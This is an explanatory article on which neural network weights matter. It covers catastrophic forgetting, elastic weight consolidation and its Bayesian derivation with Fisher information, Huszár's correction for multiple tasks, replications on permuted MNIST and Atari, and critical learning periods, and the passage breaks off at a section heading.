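# Catastrophic Forgetting and Critical Learning Periods as Evidence About Which Neural Network Parameters Matter

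## What would it mean for one parameter to matter more than another?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values, and a large network has millions or billions of them. Some weights can change a lot with little effect on what the network does, while a small change to others spoils it.

Two lines of research offer evidence about which weights matter. The first concerns catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of performance on an earlier task when a network trains on a later one. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which scores every weight after the first task and then holds the high-scoring weights near their old values. The second concerns critical learning periods, stretches of training during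 which a temporary corruption of the data lowers final performance even after long training on clean data. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) reported such periods in image classifiers. Both papers used a statistic called Fisher information to identify which parts of a network matter, but they used it at different times and to answer different questions.

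### How training sets the weights

A typical network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. An image classifier takes pixel values as input and outputs a probability for each possible label. Below, $\theta$ is the full list of weights, and $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the network with those weights assigns to label $y$ when the input is $x$.

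The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over the dataset. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. It then moves every weight a little way against its slope:

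$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

The slopes depend only on the data in use at that moment. Suppose a network is trained on task A and then on task B. During the second stage, a weight that task A depends on will move whenever that helps with task B, and nothing in the procedure pulls it back. Mixing the data of both tasks avoids this, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues note, but it requires storing the old data and replaying it, and the amount stored grows with the number of tasks.

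### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. As French recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), they trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it answered all of them correctly, and then trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2. Correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People forget more gradually, as in a 1959 study where volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task closer to that one, they saw the same collapse. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) also found rapid forgetting of well-learned items, in models of how people recognise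 things they have studied.

French traced catastrophic forgetting to the way a network stores everything in a single set of shared weights. Sharing weights lets the network generalise from old examples to new ones, but it also causes new learning to overwrite old. He pictured training as movement through a space with one dimension per weight. The network reaches a point that suits the first task, then moves to one that suits the second. Forgetting is catastrophic when the second point is useless for the first task. Even a short move can do this, because the space has what he called "weight cliffs". Most early remedies tried to store different memories in different units, which made generalisation worse.

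Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks often relearned old material very quickly, even when their test scores had shown no sign of remembering it. A collapse in test performance therefore does not by itself show that the weights have lost all trace of the old task, although later work found that some forgetting is more thorough. Forgetting is still a problem beyond the small networks in which McCloskey and Cohen found it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, describes modern deep networks as almost completely lacking the ability to learn continually.

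### Critical periods in animals

The idea of a critical period comes from biology, and the best-known case is vision. In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of young kittens shut, which let in diffuse light but no shapes. Wiesel recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (1981), that kittens that spent their first three months this way were blind in the deprived eye, and most cells in their primary visual cortex responded only to the other eye. Long closure in adult cats had no such effect. Wiesel put the critical period at three to four months in cats. Macaque monkeys were most vulnerable in their first six weeks and had lost this plasticity by one and a half to two years of age.

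The monkey experiments also showed where the change occurred. The retina of a deprived eye looked normal, and the relay cells between eye and cortex still responded briskly, so the connections into the cortex must have changed. Early on, the change was reversible. When the team closed a monkey's right eye for its first three weeks, then reopened it and closed the left eye for about eight months, nearly all the cells they recorded came to respond only to the right eye. The same switch had no effect in another monkey at the age of one year.

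Two later papers qualify the textbook version. Mitchell (2025), in *My 50 Year Odyssey to Develop Behavioral Methods*, describes a kitten that had one eye closed from day 7 to day 37 and then spent ten days in total darkness. About two months after it came out of the dark, both eyes had normal acuity. Damage that looks permanent under ordinary conditions may therefore be reversible with an unusual treatment. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, argue that vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open, so the critical period has an end but no separate beginning. They also object to the field's standard measure, ocular dominance, which records how strongly each eye drives a cell. They point out that ocular dominance has no known function, and that a cell that seems to respond to only one eye can have normal tuning for depth. The same concern applies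 to any importance score for a network's weights, since a quantity that is convenient to measure may not track what the network can do.

### Four senses of "matters"

Someone who calls a weight important could mean any of four things:

- Sensitivity: the network's output changes if one nudges the weight slightly.
- Removal: performance drops if one deletes the weight, which in practice means setting it to zero.
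- Contribution: the weight's own movement during training brought the loss down.
- Timing: the weight had to take shape during a particular stretch of training, and could not have done so later.

A weight can matter in one of these senses but not in another. Removing a weight that equals zero changes nothing, yet the output may respond strongly to a small change in it. A weight that started at a useful random value and never moved has contributed nothing in the sense above, though removing it could do real harm. The output may also be highly sensitive to a weight at the end of training even if that weight didn't matter at all when it reached its value.

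EWC relies on sensitivity, which it measures once, after a task is finished. Training on a second task can move weights a long way, so the method works only if the effect of a tiny change predicts the damage from a larger one reasonably well.

In the critical-period experiments, Achille and colleagues corrupted the training images for some number of epochs and recorded the final accuracy. The results show when the network was vulnerable, but not which weights were responsible. To connect the timing to the weights, they tracked Fisher information through training. Fisher information is again a measure of sensitivity, here summed over a layer or the whole network.

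Neither group measured a weight's importance by removing it. Achille and colleagues write that weights with low Fisher information can be changed or "pruned" with little effect, but they infer this from sensitivity, and the worked example below shows how that inference can fail. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite a more direct test from the neuroscience behind EWC. Learning a skill enlarges some of the small spines through which a mouse's neurons receive signals, and in the experiments they cite, erasing those spines erased the skill.

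Some scores measure how much each weight contributed to reducing the loss during training. If a training step changes weight $i$ by $\Delta\theta_i$, the loss changes by roughly $\Delta\theta_i$ times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adding these products over all the steps gives each weight's share of the total improvement. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) combined a score of this type with Fisher information, because the Fisher information of the finished network does not reflect the path training took.

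### Fisher information

Fisher information puts a number on sensitivity. Take an input $x$ from the dataset, draw a label $y$ at random according to the network's own predicted probabilities, and compute the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y|x)$, which gives the rate at which the log probability of that label changes as each weight changes. The Fisher information matrix is the average, over inputs and labels, of this gradient multiplied by itself:

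$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y|x)}\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y|x)\; \nabla \log p_\theta(y|x)^\top\right]$$

The matrix has one row and one column per weight, so a network with a million weights has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries. Nobody stores that, and both lines of research use a summary. The diagonal keeps one entry per weight,

$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y p_\theta(y|x)\; g_i(x,y)^2\Big]$$

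where $g_i(x,y)$ is the slope of $\log p_\theta(y|x)$ with respect to weight $i$. This is the score that EWC uses. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, explains the choice simply: the entries measure how much the network's output would change with a small change in each parameter. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, a single number for a layer or a network, and it is what Achille and colleagues plot. The labels in both formulas come from the network's predictions. Many programs substitute the labels in the dataset and so compute a different quantity, the empirical Fisher.

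The link between this average of squared slopes and a change in output takes a few lines to derive. Let $d$ be a small change to the weights. The usual measure of the difference between the old and the new predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two probabilities, which is zero when the predictions agree exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+d}) = \sum_y p_\theta(y|x)\left[\log p_\theta(y|x) - \log p_{\theta+d}(y|x)\right]$$

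Expand the last term to second order in $d$:

$$\log p_{\theta+d} \approx \log p_\theta + d^\top \nabla \log p_\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top \left(\nabla^2 \log p_\theta\right) d$$

The $\log p_\theta$ terms cancel. The term in $d$ leaves $-d^\top \sum_y p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$. Since $p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$ is just $\nabla p_\theta$, this equals $-d^\top \nabla \sum_y p_\theta$. Probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero, so the term vanishes. What remains is

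$$\mathrm{KL} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top\, \mathbb{E}_y\left[\nabla^2 \log p_\theta\right] d$$

Differentiating $\log p_\theta$ twice gives $\nabla^2 p_\theta / p_\theta$ minus the gradient of $\log p_\theta$ times itself. The average of $\nabla^2 p_\theta / p_\theta$ is zero, again because probabilities add up to 1. The two minus signs cancel, and after averaging over inputs the result is

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top F d$$

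Doubling a nudge therefore quadruples the change in output. *An information upper bound for probability sensitivity* (2022) shows that the result is the same with the two distributions in the opposite order. Achille and colleagues leave out the factor of one half that Chaudhry and colleagues include in the formula. This slip doesn't affect their argument, because a constant factor changes neither the ranking of weights nor the shape of a curve over time.

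### A worked example

The smallest case is a single logistic unit, with one input $x$ and one weight $w$, which gives the answer "yes" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-wx})$. The slope of $\log p$ with respect to $w$ is $(1-p)x$. The slope of $\log(1-p)$, for the answer "no", is $-px$. Squaring each slope and weighting it by the probability of its answer gives

$$F = p\,(1-p)^2x^2 + (1-p)\,p^2x^2 = p(1-p)x^2$$

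With $x = 1$, the Fisher information is 0.25 when the unit's output is most uncertain, at $p = 0.5$, and 0.0099 when it is nearly certain, at $p = 0.99$. Changing the weight by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.00125 in the first case and about one twenty-fifth of that in the second. Fisher information also depends on the input, so a weight attached to a pixel that is zero in every training image has a Fisher information of exactly zero, whatever the weight's value.

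The same unit shows how far sensitivity and removal can part. Let the correct answer be "yes" and $x = 1$, and compare three values of the weight:

| Weight | Predicted probability | Fisher information | Rise in loss if the weight is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.68 |

The two rankings are opposite. The weight of 4.6 has the lowest Fisher information because the prediction is already close to certain and a small change to the weight barely moves it, but without that weight the unit does no better than chance. The derivation holds for small changes, and going from 4.6 to 0 is a large one. For that change the formula predicts a KL divergence of about 0.10, and the true value is 0.64. The two rankings may agree much better in a real network, which has many weights and many inputs, but that has to be tested by experiment.

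The diagonal also leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose the unit has two inputs, both equal to 1, with a weight on each. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged, yet the diagonal scores count it as two harmful changes. Raising both by the same amount does twice the damage that the diagonal predicts. The off-diagonal entries would correct these errors, but a method with one score per weight cannot use them.

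### Fisher information and curvature

Fisher information is also related to the curvature of the loss, which is how steeply the loss climbs as the weights move away from a point. Curvature is a more exact version of French's cliffs, and is recorded in the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, shows that the Fisher matrix is the Hessian one would expect if the labels came from the network's own predictions. The true Hessian uses the labels in the dataset. When the network gives nearly all its probability to the correct labels, the two sets of labels are nearly the same, so the two matrices are too.

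Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) show in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that, for the usual classification and regression losses, the Hessian is the Fisher matrix plus a remainder that depends on the network's remaining errors. The remainder is zero if the network fits the data perfectly, and it is always zero in the single logistic unit. In a deep network it can be nonzero even at a minimum of the loss, if the network still gets many examples wrong. Kirkpatrick and colleagues say more loosely that the Fisher is equivalent to the second derivative of the loss "near a minimum". A very good fit causes a different problem in a classifier, because as predictions approach certainty the Fisher information and the curvature both shrink towards zero, as they do in the logistic unit at $p = 0.99$.

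What a Fisher score means therefore depends on when it is measured. EWC computes its scores at the end of a task, when the network usually fits the data well and a high score can reasonably be taken to mean that changing the parameter would sharply increase the old task's loss. Achille and colleagues track the trace of the Fisher matrix from the first epochs, when the network still makes many errors and the matrix may approximate curvature poorly. The trace still measures how strongly the network's outputs, right or wrong, respond to small changes in the weights, because the derivation from KL divergence doesn't require a good fit.

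## How does elastic weight consolidation choose which weights to protect?

EWC adds a little work at the end of each task. Once the network has finished task A, the program saves a copy of the weights, $\theta^*_A$, and goes over A's data again to compute the diagonal Fisher score $F_i$ of every weight. After that it can throw the data away. While the network trains on task B, the program minimises B's loss plus a penalty for moving away from the saved weights:

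$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

The experimenter sets $\lambda$, which fixes how much the old task counts against the new one. In DeepMind's *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, a plain-language account from the company where Kirkpatrick worked, the penalty is a spring whose stiffness is proportional to the importance of the connection. The image fits the mathematics well. The slope of the penalty for weight $i$ is $\lambda F_i(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})$, which grows in proportion to the distance from the old value, as the pull of a spring does. Putting this slope into the gradient descent rule gives

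$$\theta_i \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda F_i)\,\theta_i + \eta\lambda F_i\,\theta^*_{A,i} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_B}{\partial \theta_i}$$

If $\eta\lambda F_i$ is 0.01, each step moves the weight 1% of the way back to its saved value and adds the ordinary step for task B. A weight whose score $F_i$ is zero trains as if there were no penalty. If the score is positive, the weight settles where the penalty's pull balances the slope of task B's loss, and a higher score tends to put that point closer to the saved value. The product $\eta\lambda F_i$ also has to stay below 2. Above 2, each pull carries the weight past its saved value to a point farther away than where it started, so the weight moves back and forth in growing swings.

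So far the score could be any number that tracks importance. A Bayesian argument is the reason for using Fisher information and squaring the distance, but almost every step of it needs an assumption that a real network may not satisfy.

### From Bayes' rule to the penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues treat training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Before seeing any data, one has a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over possible weights. Data turn the prior into a posterior, $p(\theta|\mathcal{D})$, which gives more probability to weights that predict the data well. Write $\mathcal{D}_A$ and $\mathcal{D}_B$ for the data of the two tasks. Bayes' rule gives

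$$\log p(\theta|\mathcal{D}_A,\mathcal{D}_B) = \log p(\mathcal{D}_A,\mathcal{D}_B|\theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log p(\mathcal{D}_A,\mathcal{D}_B)$$

Now assume that the two datasets are independent once the weights are known. The first term on the right splits into $\log p(\mathcal{D}_A|\theta) + \log p(\mathcal{D}_B|\theta)$. Bayes' rule for task A alone lets one replace $\log p(\mathcal{D}_A|\theta) + \log p(\theta)$ with $\log p(\theta|\mathcal{D}_A) + \log p(\mathcal{D}_A)$, and the result is

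$$\log p(\theta|\mathcal{D}_A,\mathcal{D}_B) = \log p(\theta|\mathcal{D}_A) - L_B(\theta) - \log p(\mathcal{D}_B|\mathcal{D}_A)$$

Here $L_B(\theta)$ is $-\log p(\mathcal{D}_B|\theta)$, the loss on task B summed over its examples. The first term on the right is the log of the posterior after task A, which serves as the prior for task B. This term contains all the information that A's data can contribute. So far the equation is exact, so a learner that could store the exact posterior would lose nothing by seeing the tasks one after the other.

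Kirkpatrick and colleagues mistakenly wrote the last term as $\log p(\mathcal{D}_B)$, which *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) corrected. *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)* (Aich, 2021), a step-by-step derivation of the method, makes the same substitution because it treats the tasks as independent, but they are independent only given the weights. Similarly, if a coin's bias is known, earlier flips give no further information about the next one, but if the bias is unknown, a run of heads makes another head more likely. The mistake doesn't affect which weights are best, because the term doesn't contain $\theta$.

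The trouble is that nobody can store the exact posterior of a network with millions of weights. EWC replaces it with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the peak of a distribution. David MacKay had applied the technique to neural networks in 1992. Assume that training on task A has reached a minimum of $-\log p(\theta|\mathcal{D}_A)$ at $\theta^*_A$, and expand around that point to second order:

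$$-\log p(\theta|\mathcal{D}_A) \approx \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*_A)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*_A)$$

The first-order term is missing because the slope at a minimum is zero. $H$ is the Hessian of the left-hand side at $\theta^*_A$. A distribution whose log is a downward-opening quadratic is Gaussian. This one has mean $\theta^*_A$ and precision $H$, where precision is the inverse of variance. If a single weight has a precision of 10, its standard deviation is about 0.32, so task A's data constrain it to a narrow range. With a precision of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3.2, and a wide range of values would have worked almost as well for task A. EWC treats a weight as important if the old data constrain it tightly.

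The posterior of a neural network has many peaks, since swapping two hidden units along with all their connections gives a different list of weights that computes exactly the same function. A Gaussian has only one peak, so the approximation describes only the area around the peak that training found. This may be enough for EWC if the weights stay nearby, but the quadratic contains no information about the loss further out. Huszár adds that, under some regularity conditions, the Laplace approximation becomes exact as the amount of data goes to infinity, but with finite data it tends to make the posterior too narrow.

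The next step replaces the Hessian with Fisher information. If the network's predictions on task A are nearly perfect, then

$$H \approx N_A F + H_{\text{prior}}$$

where $N_A$ is the number of training examples. It appears because the log probability of the dataset is a sum over examples, while $F$ is an average. $H_{\text{prior}}$ is the curvature of the prior, which EWC ignores. Huszár keeps it, in the form of a constant $\lambda_{\text{prior}}$ added to every weight's score, and this corresponds to the common practice of weight decay (a mild pull of all weights towards zero during training). With that constant, even a weight with zero Fisher information gets a little protection.

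Kirkpatrick and colleagues give two practical reasons for preferring the Fisher matrix to the Hessian. It requires only first derivatives, which training computes anyway, and it never has negative curvature. The second property matters because training usually stops a little short of an exact minimum, where some second derivatives can be negative. If a weight had a negative score, the penalty would keep falling as the weight moved further from its old value. Each diagonal Fisher entry is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative.

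EWC then drops the off-diagonal entries of $F$, which amounts to assuming that the weights are independent under the posterior. That assumption is false whenever a change in one weight can make up for a change in another, and later methods keep some of these interactions. Without the off-diagonal entries, the running time grows linearly with the number of weights and the number of examples, and the program stores only two extra numbers per weight, the old value and the score.

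The last change replaces $N_A$ with an adjustable $\lambda$. Under the strict derivation, $\lambda$ should equal $N_A$ if B's loss is a sum over examples, or $N_A/N_B$ if it is an average, which is 1 for two datasets of the same size. In practice, experimenters search for the value that works best, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for their Atari games. Huszár interprets the free $\lambda$ as a way to better control an approximation whose quality depends on sample size. Tuning $\lambda$ somewhat weakens the Bayesian justification, because the theory then sets only the relative stiffness of the springs. Experimenters find the overall stiffness by trial and error, which requires some way of checking performance on the old task.

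To do well on both tasks, EWC also needs some good solution to B to lie near $\theta^*_A$, which Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that this is likely because large networks are overparameterised. They have more weights than a task requires, so many different settings give the same performance. If solutions to B are that plentiful, one is probably close to the solution for A. Aich states a stronger condition, that the regions of good weights for all the tasks always overlap. This condition gets harder to meet as tasks accumulate, since each new task can only shrink the region that suits them all.

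### The same penalty without Bayes

One can also arrive at the penalty by asking directly what training on B should leave alone, as Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, does. Require that the loss on each old example stay where it was. If $g_n$ is the gradient of the loss on example $n$ and $d$ is the change in the weights, that loss changes by roughly $g_n^\top d$. Squaring these changes, so that rises and falls both count, and averaging over the $N$ old examples gives

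$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (g_n^\top d)^2 = d^\top\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n g_n g_n^\top\right)d$$

The matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher, the version that uses the dataset's labels. Keeping only its diagonal gives the EWC penalty. This derivation doesn't require a prior, a Gaussian approximation, or the assumption that the weights are at a minimum of the loss.

A weakness of Fisher scores is that an example adds less to them as the network's prediction for it approaches certainty. In the logistic unit, an example classified correctly with probability 0.99 adds 1/1,600 as much to the score as one with the same input and a probability of 0.6. Yet later training can still make the network forget the confident example, as Wiest points out. A weight could therefore be essential to thousands of confidently classified images and still get a low score.

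### Earlier quadratic penalties

Replacing old data with a quadratic function predates EWC. In *Using noise to compute error surfaces in connectionist networks* (2002), Robert French and Nick Chater fed random inputs to the network to build a quadratic approximation of the old error surface. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe this method as slow because it recomputes the curvature at each sample. Eric Eaton and Paul Ruvolo's ELLA, an "efficient lifelong learning algorithm" from 2013, computes and inverts matrices with as many rows as there are parameters. That is impractical for a large network, so researchers mostly applied ELLA to linear and logistic regression. EWC improved on these methods mainly by reducing the computation. It uses a diagonal score that a program can compute by ordinary backpropagation (the standard procedure for finding gradients), which made the approach practical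 for deep networks.

### A worked example with two weights

Take a model with two weights that has finished task A at $\theta^*_A = (1, 1)$, with Fisher scores of 10 and 0.1. Let task B have the loss

$$L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1-3)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_2-3)^2$$

so that B's optimum is at (3, 3) and both weights matter equally to it. At the starting point B's loss is 4. With $\lambda = 1$, EWC minimises

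$$L_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[10(\theta_1-1)^2 + 0.1(\theta_2-1)^2\right]$$

Setting the slope for each weight to zero gives $(\theta_1 - 3) + 10(\theta_1-1) = 0$, so $\theta_1 = 13/11 \approx 1.18$, and $(\theta_2-3) + 0.1(\theta_2-1) = 0$, so $\theta_2 = 3.1/1.1 \approx 2.82$. The first weight hardly moves, while the second moves most of the way to B's optimum. For comparison, a uniform penalty can use the average of the two scores, 5.05, for both weights.

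| Method | Final weights | Rise in A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (3, 3) | 20.2 | 0 |
| Uniform penalty of 5.05 | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.55 | 2.79 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 1$ | (1.18, 2.82) | 0.33 | 1.67 |

EWC gives a lower loss than the uniform penalty on both tasks. Lowering the uniform penalty's strength to about 1.8 brings task B's loss down to 1.67, the same as under EWC, but task A's loss then rises by 2.53, nearly eight times as much as under EWC. The uniform penalty mostly restrains a weight that has little effect on task A's loss.

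A larger $\lambda$ preserves performance on task A but worsens it on task B. At $\lambda = 10$, A's loss rises by only 0.05 and B's ends at 2.46. At $\lambda = 0.1$, A's loss rises by 5.20 and B's ends at 0.50. The benefit also depends on assigning each score to the correct weight. If the scores were swapped, the penalty would hold the second weight and release the first. A's loss would then rise by 16.5, but B's would still be 1.67, so the error could not be detected from B's loss alone.

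In this example, A's loss is exactly quadratic and the weights don't interact in it, so with $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is identical to A's loss, and EWC finds the same weights as training on both tasks together. In a real network, the penalty only approximates the old task's loss.

In another respect the example is harsh. Task B has a single optimum, and reaching it means moving a weight that task A needs. Almost all of the remaining 1.67 comes from that weight. Overparameterisation would give task B a choice of solutions, which one can imitate by letting B's loss depend only on the sum of the weights:

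$$L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2-6)^2$$

Now any pair that adds up to 6 solves task B. Plain gradient descent from (1, 1) moves both weights equally and ends at (3, 3) again, raising A's loss by 20.2. EWC ends at about (1.04, 4.60), which raises A's loss by 0.66 and reduces B's to 0.06. It gets close to solving both tasks because it can solve B almost entirely by changing the second weight, even though the nearest solution to B in ordinary distance is still (3, 3). EWC therefore needs a solution that is near the old weights in the directions with high scores. The solution can be far away in other directions, provided the quadratic approximation still holds there.

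### Three or more tasks

Kirkpatrick and colleagues say that when EWC learns a third task, C, it tries to keep the weights close to the solutions for both A and B. They say it can do this with two separate penalties or with one, because the sum of two quadratic penalties is also quadratic. For a single weight with scores $F_A$ and $F_B$, the combined penalty has strength $F_A + F_B$ and is centred on the average of $\theta^*_A$ and $\theta^*_B$, weighted by those scores.

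Huszár objected that adding another penalty centred on $\theta^*_A$ after training on task B counts task A twice, which biases the method towards early tasks. The network reached $\theta^*_B$ while a penalty was already pulling it towards $\theta^*_A$, so $\theta^*_B$ is a compromise that already reflects task A.

One weight and three tasks are enough to show the effect. Let each task have a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - c)^2$, with $c$ equal to 0 for A, 3 for B and 6 for C, so that every score is 1. Training on all three together would set the weight to the average, 3. Training in sequence with $\lambda = 1$ sets it to 0 after task A and 1.5 after task B. Separate penalties centred on 0 and 1.5 then set it to 2.5 after task C, which is too close to A's optimum. That value is an average in which A's optimum counts for one half, B's for only one sixth and C's for one third.

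Huszár's remedy is to apply the Laplace approximation again after each task. What the network minimises during task B is B's loss plus the penalty from A. At $\theta^*_B$ the slope of that sum is zero, and its curvature is A's contribution plus B's. Expanding it there to second order gives a single penalty for task C:

$$L(\theta) = L_C(\theta) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i S_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{B,i})^2, \qquad S_i = \lambda_B F_{B,i} + \lambda_A F_{A,i}$$

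A single penalty uses the sum of the scores and is centred on the most recent solution. In the example, this penalty has strength 2 and centre 1.5, and the weight ends at exactly 3, as it would in joint training. After each further task, the program adds the new scores to the sum, moves the centre to the new solution, and can discard all older solutions. Huszár notes that storage therefore doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Separate penalties need not take more storage either if the program keeps only their combined strength and centre, so the real difference between the two versions is where the centre lies.

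With a single penalty, the learner can no longer remove one task's contribution. Huszár also worked out a version with a separate penalty for each task and corrected centres. In the example, B's corrected centre is 3, B's own optimum, instead of the compromise at 1.5, and penalties centred on 0 and 3 again lead to the right answer for task C. If B's data become available once more, the learner can drop B's penalty and retrain on the data as if B were a new task. This replaces an approximation that may be out of date, because $F_A$ and $F_B$ describe the network as it was when it finished each task, and the weights may have moved far since. The separate penalties also give a running estimate of how much worse the network has become at each old task.

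Huszár's argument also appeared in 2018 as a letter in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the journal that had published EWC. In *Reply to Huszár*, published in the same journal, Kirkpatrick and colleagues agreed that the two penalties differ once there are more than two tasks, but defended their own as empirically valid. The two positions are compatible. As Huszár had already pointed out, a search over $\lambda$ can partly hide the bias by giving later tasks more weight. In the example, raising B's $\lambda$ to 4 during task C changes the ratio of A's influence to B's from 3:1 to 3:2, although it also cuts C's share to one sixth. Good results with a tuned $\lambda$ are therefore evidence that the original penalty is usable, but not that it weighs the tasks correctly. Huszár is right about the derivation, and van de Ven uses the single-penalty version in the 2025 comparison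 of ways to compute Fisher information.

The running sum has a cost of its own. Scores are never negative, so the total for each weight can only grow, and after enough tasks the network may have few weights left that it can move freely. Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, proposed a version they called online EWC, which shrinks the old total a little before adding the new scores:

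$$\tilde{F}_{\text{new}} = \gamma\,\tilde{F}_{\text{old}} + F_{\text{task}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1. At $\gamma = 1$ this is the plain sum, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ a task's scores keep about 35% of their original size after ten more tasks. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the network gradually forgets old tasks, which leaves room to learn new ones. Schwarz and colleagues also rescaled each task's scores to a common size before adding them, since a task with larger rewards or gradients would otherwise get more protection even if it were no more important. In online EWC, a high score for a weight may come from one recent task that depends on it heavily or from many older tasks that each depend on it a little, and the score alone doesn't show which.

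## Do the weights it protects turn out to matter?

If a network forgets less with EWC than without it, the penalty has worked, but the Fisher scores may not have picked out the right weights. Any penalty that holds a network near its old weights should reduce forgetting somewhat. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. They kept the penalty but gave every weight the same score, and they disturbed the weights directly to check whether disturbing higher-scoring weights did more damage.

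### Permuted digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each task used its own random rearrangement of the pixels, applied to every image. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so each scrambled version is as hard as the original but needs a different solution. The network had two hidden layers of 400 units. It trained on three tasks in turn, for 20 epochs each, without returning to earlier tasks' images.

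With plain gradient descent, accuracy on task A dropped once training on task B began, and dropped further during task C. A uniform penalty preserved much more of task A, but the network could then no longer learn task B properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. The uniform penalty differs from EWC only in its scores, so this comparison is evidence that the scores help identify which weights matter for task A. Task A could do without enough of the low-scoring weights for the network to learn task B.

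Kirkpatrick and colleagues also compared EWC on longer sequences with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Earlier studies using dropout had managed only two permutations. EWC's error grew modestly as tasks accumulated, while dropout alone did not scale to more tasks. To give dropout its best chance, they also stopped training on a task early if the error on held-out images from all tasks so far kept rising, and then restored the weights with the lowest average error on the earlier datasets. This procedure itself guards against forgetting, and it requires some of the old data.

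Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. EWC again beat both plain training and the uniform penalty on three permutations, but its accuracy fell short of the published figures. Loke and colleagues suggest that tuning, architecture or computing budget may explain the gap, and wonder whether the original's near-perfect results relied on undisclosed training tricks. Early stopping ended training on most tasks after only two epochs, because performance on old tasks had begun to slip. When they trained for a fixed ten epochs per task, EWC was clearly better on the first of ten permuted tasks, but its average over all ten was similar to that of plain training. EWC's advantage was more general on a sequence of rotated digits, where plain training led to more forgetting. The replication therefore supports the original finding that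 EWC helps, but how much it helps depends a good deal on the training schedule and the tasks.

### Ten Atari games

The second set of experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Kirkpatrick and colleagues picked ten games at random from a pool of 19 Atari games that a separate DQN could learn to play at human level within 50 million frames. The agent played them in long blocks, in random order, and returned to each game several times. Each game's score is scaled so that a random player gets 0 and a human-level player gets 1, and scores above 1 count as 1, so the maximum total is 10. The published curves average over ten sets of games, with four random seeds for each set.

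Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1, and the agent never learned to play more than one game. With EWC it learned several, although its total was lower than that of ten separate networks. The two curves separated once the agent returned to games that EWC had protected.

The agent also had help that a plain network would lack. It had roughly four times as many weights as a standard DQN, a separate store of recent play for each game, and a few parameters in every layer that were specific to one game. A separate module identified the current game, and replacing its predictions with the true label improved the total score only modestly. EWC began to protect the weights important to a game only after the agent had seen 20 million frames of it.

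This experiment compared EWC with no penalty at all. It shows that the penalty can reduce forgetting on much harder tasks than scrambled digits, but not whether Fisher scores work better than equal ones on these games. Because EWC did worse than the ten separate networks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected the scores and tested them directly.

### Do two tasks rely on the same weights?

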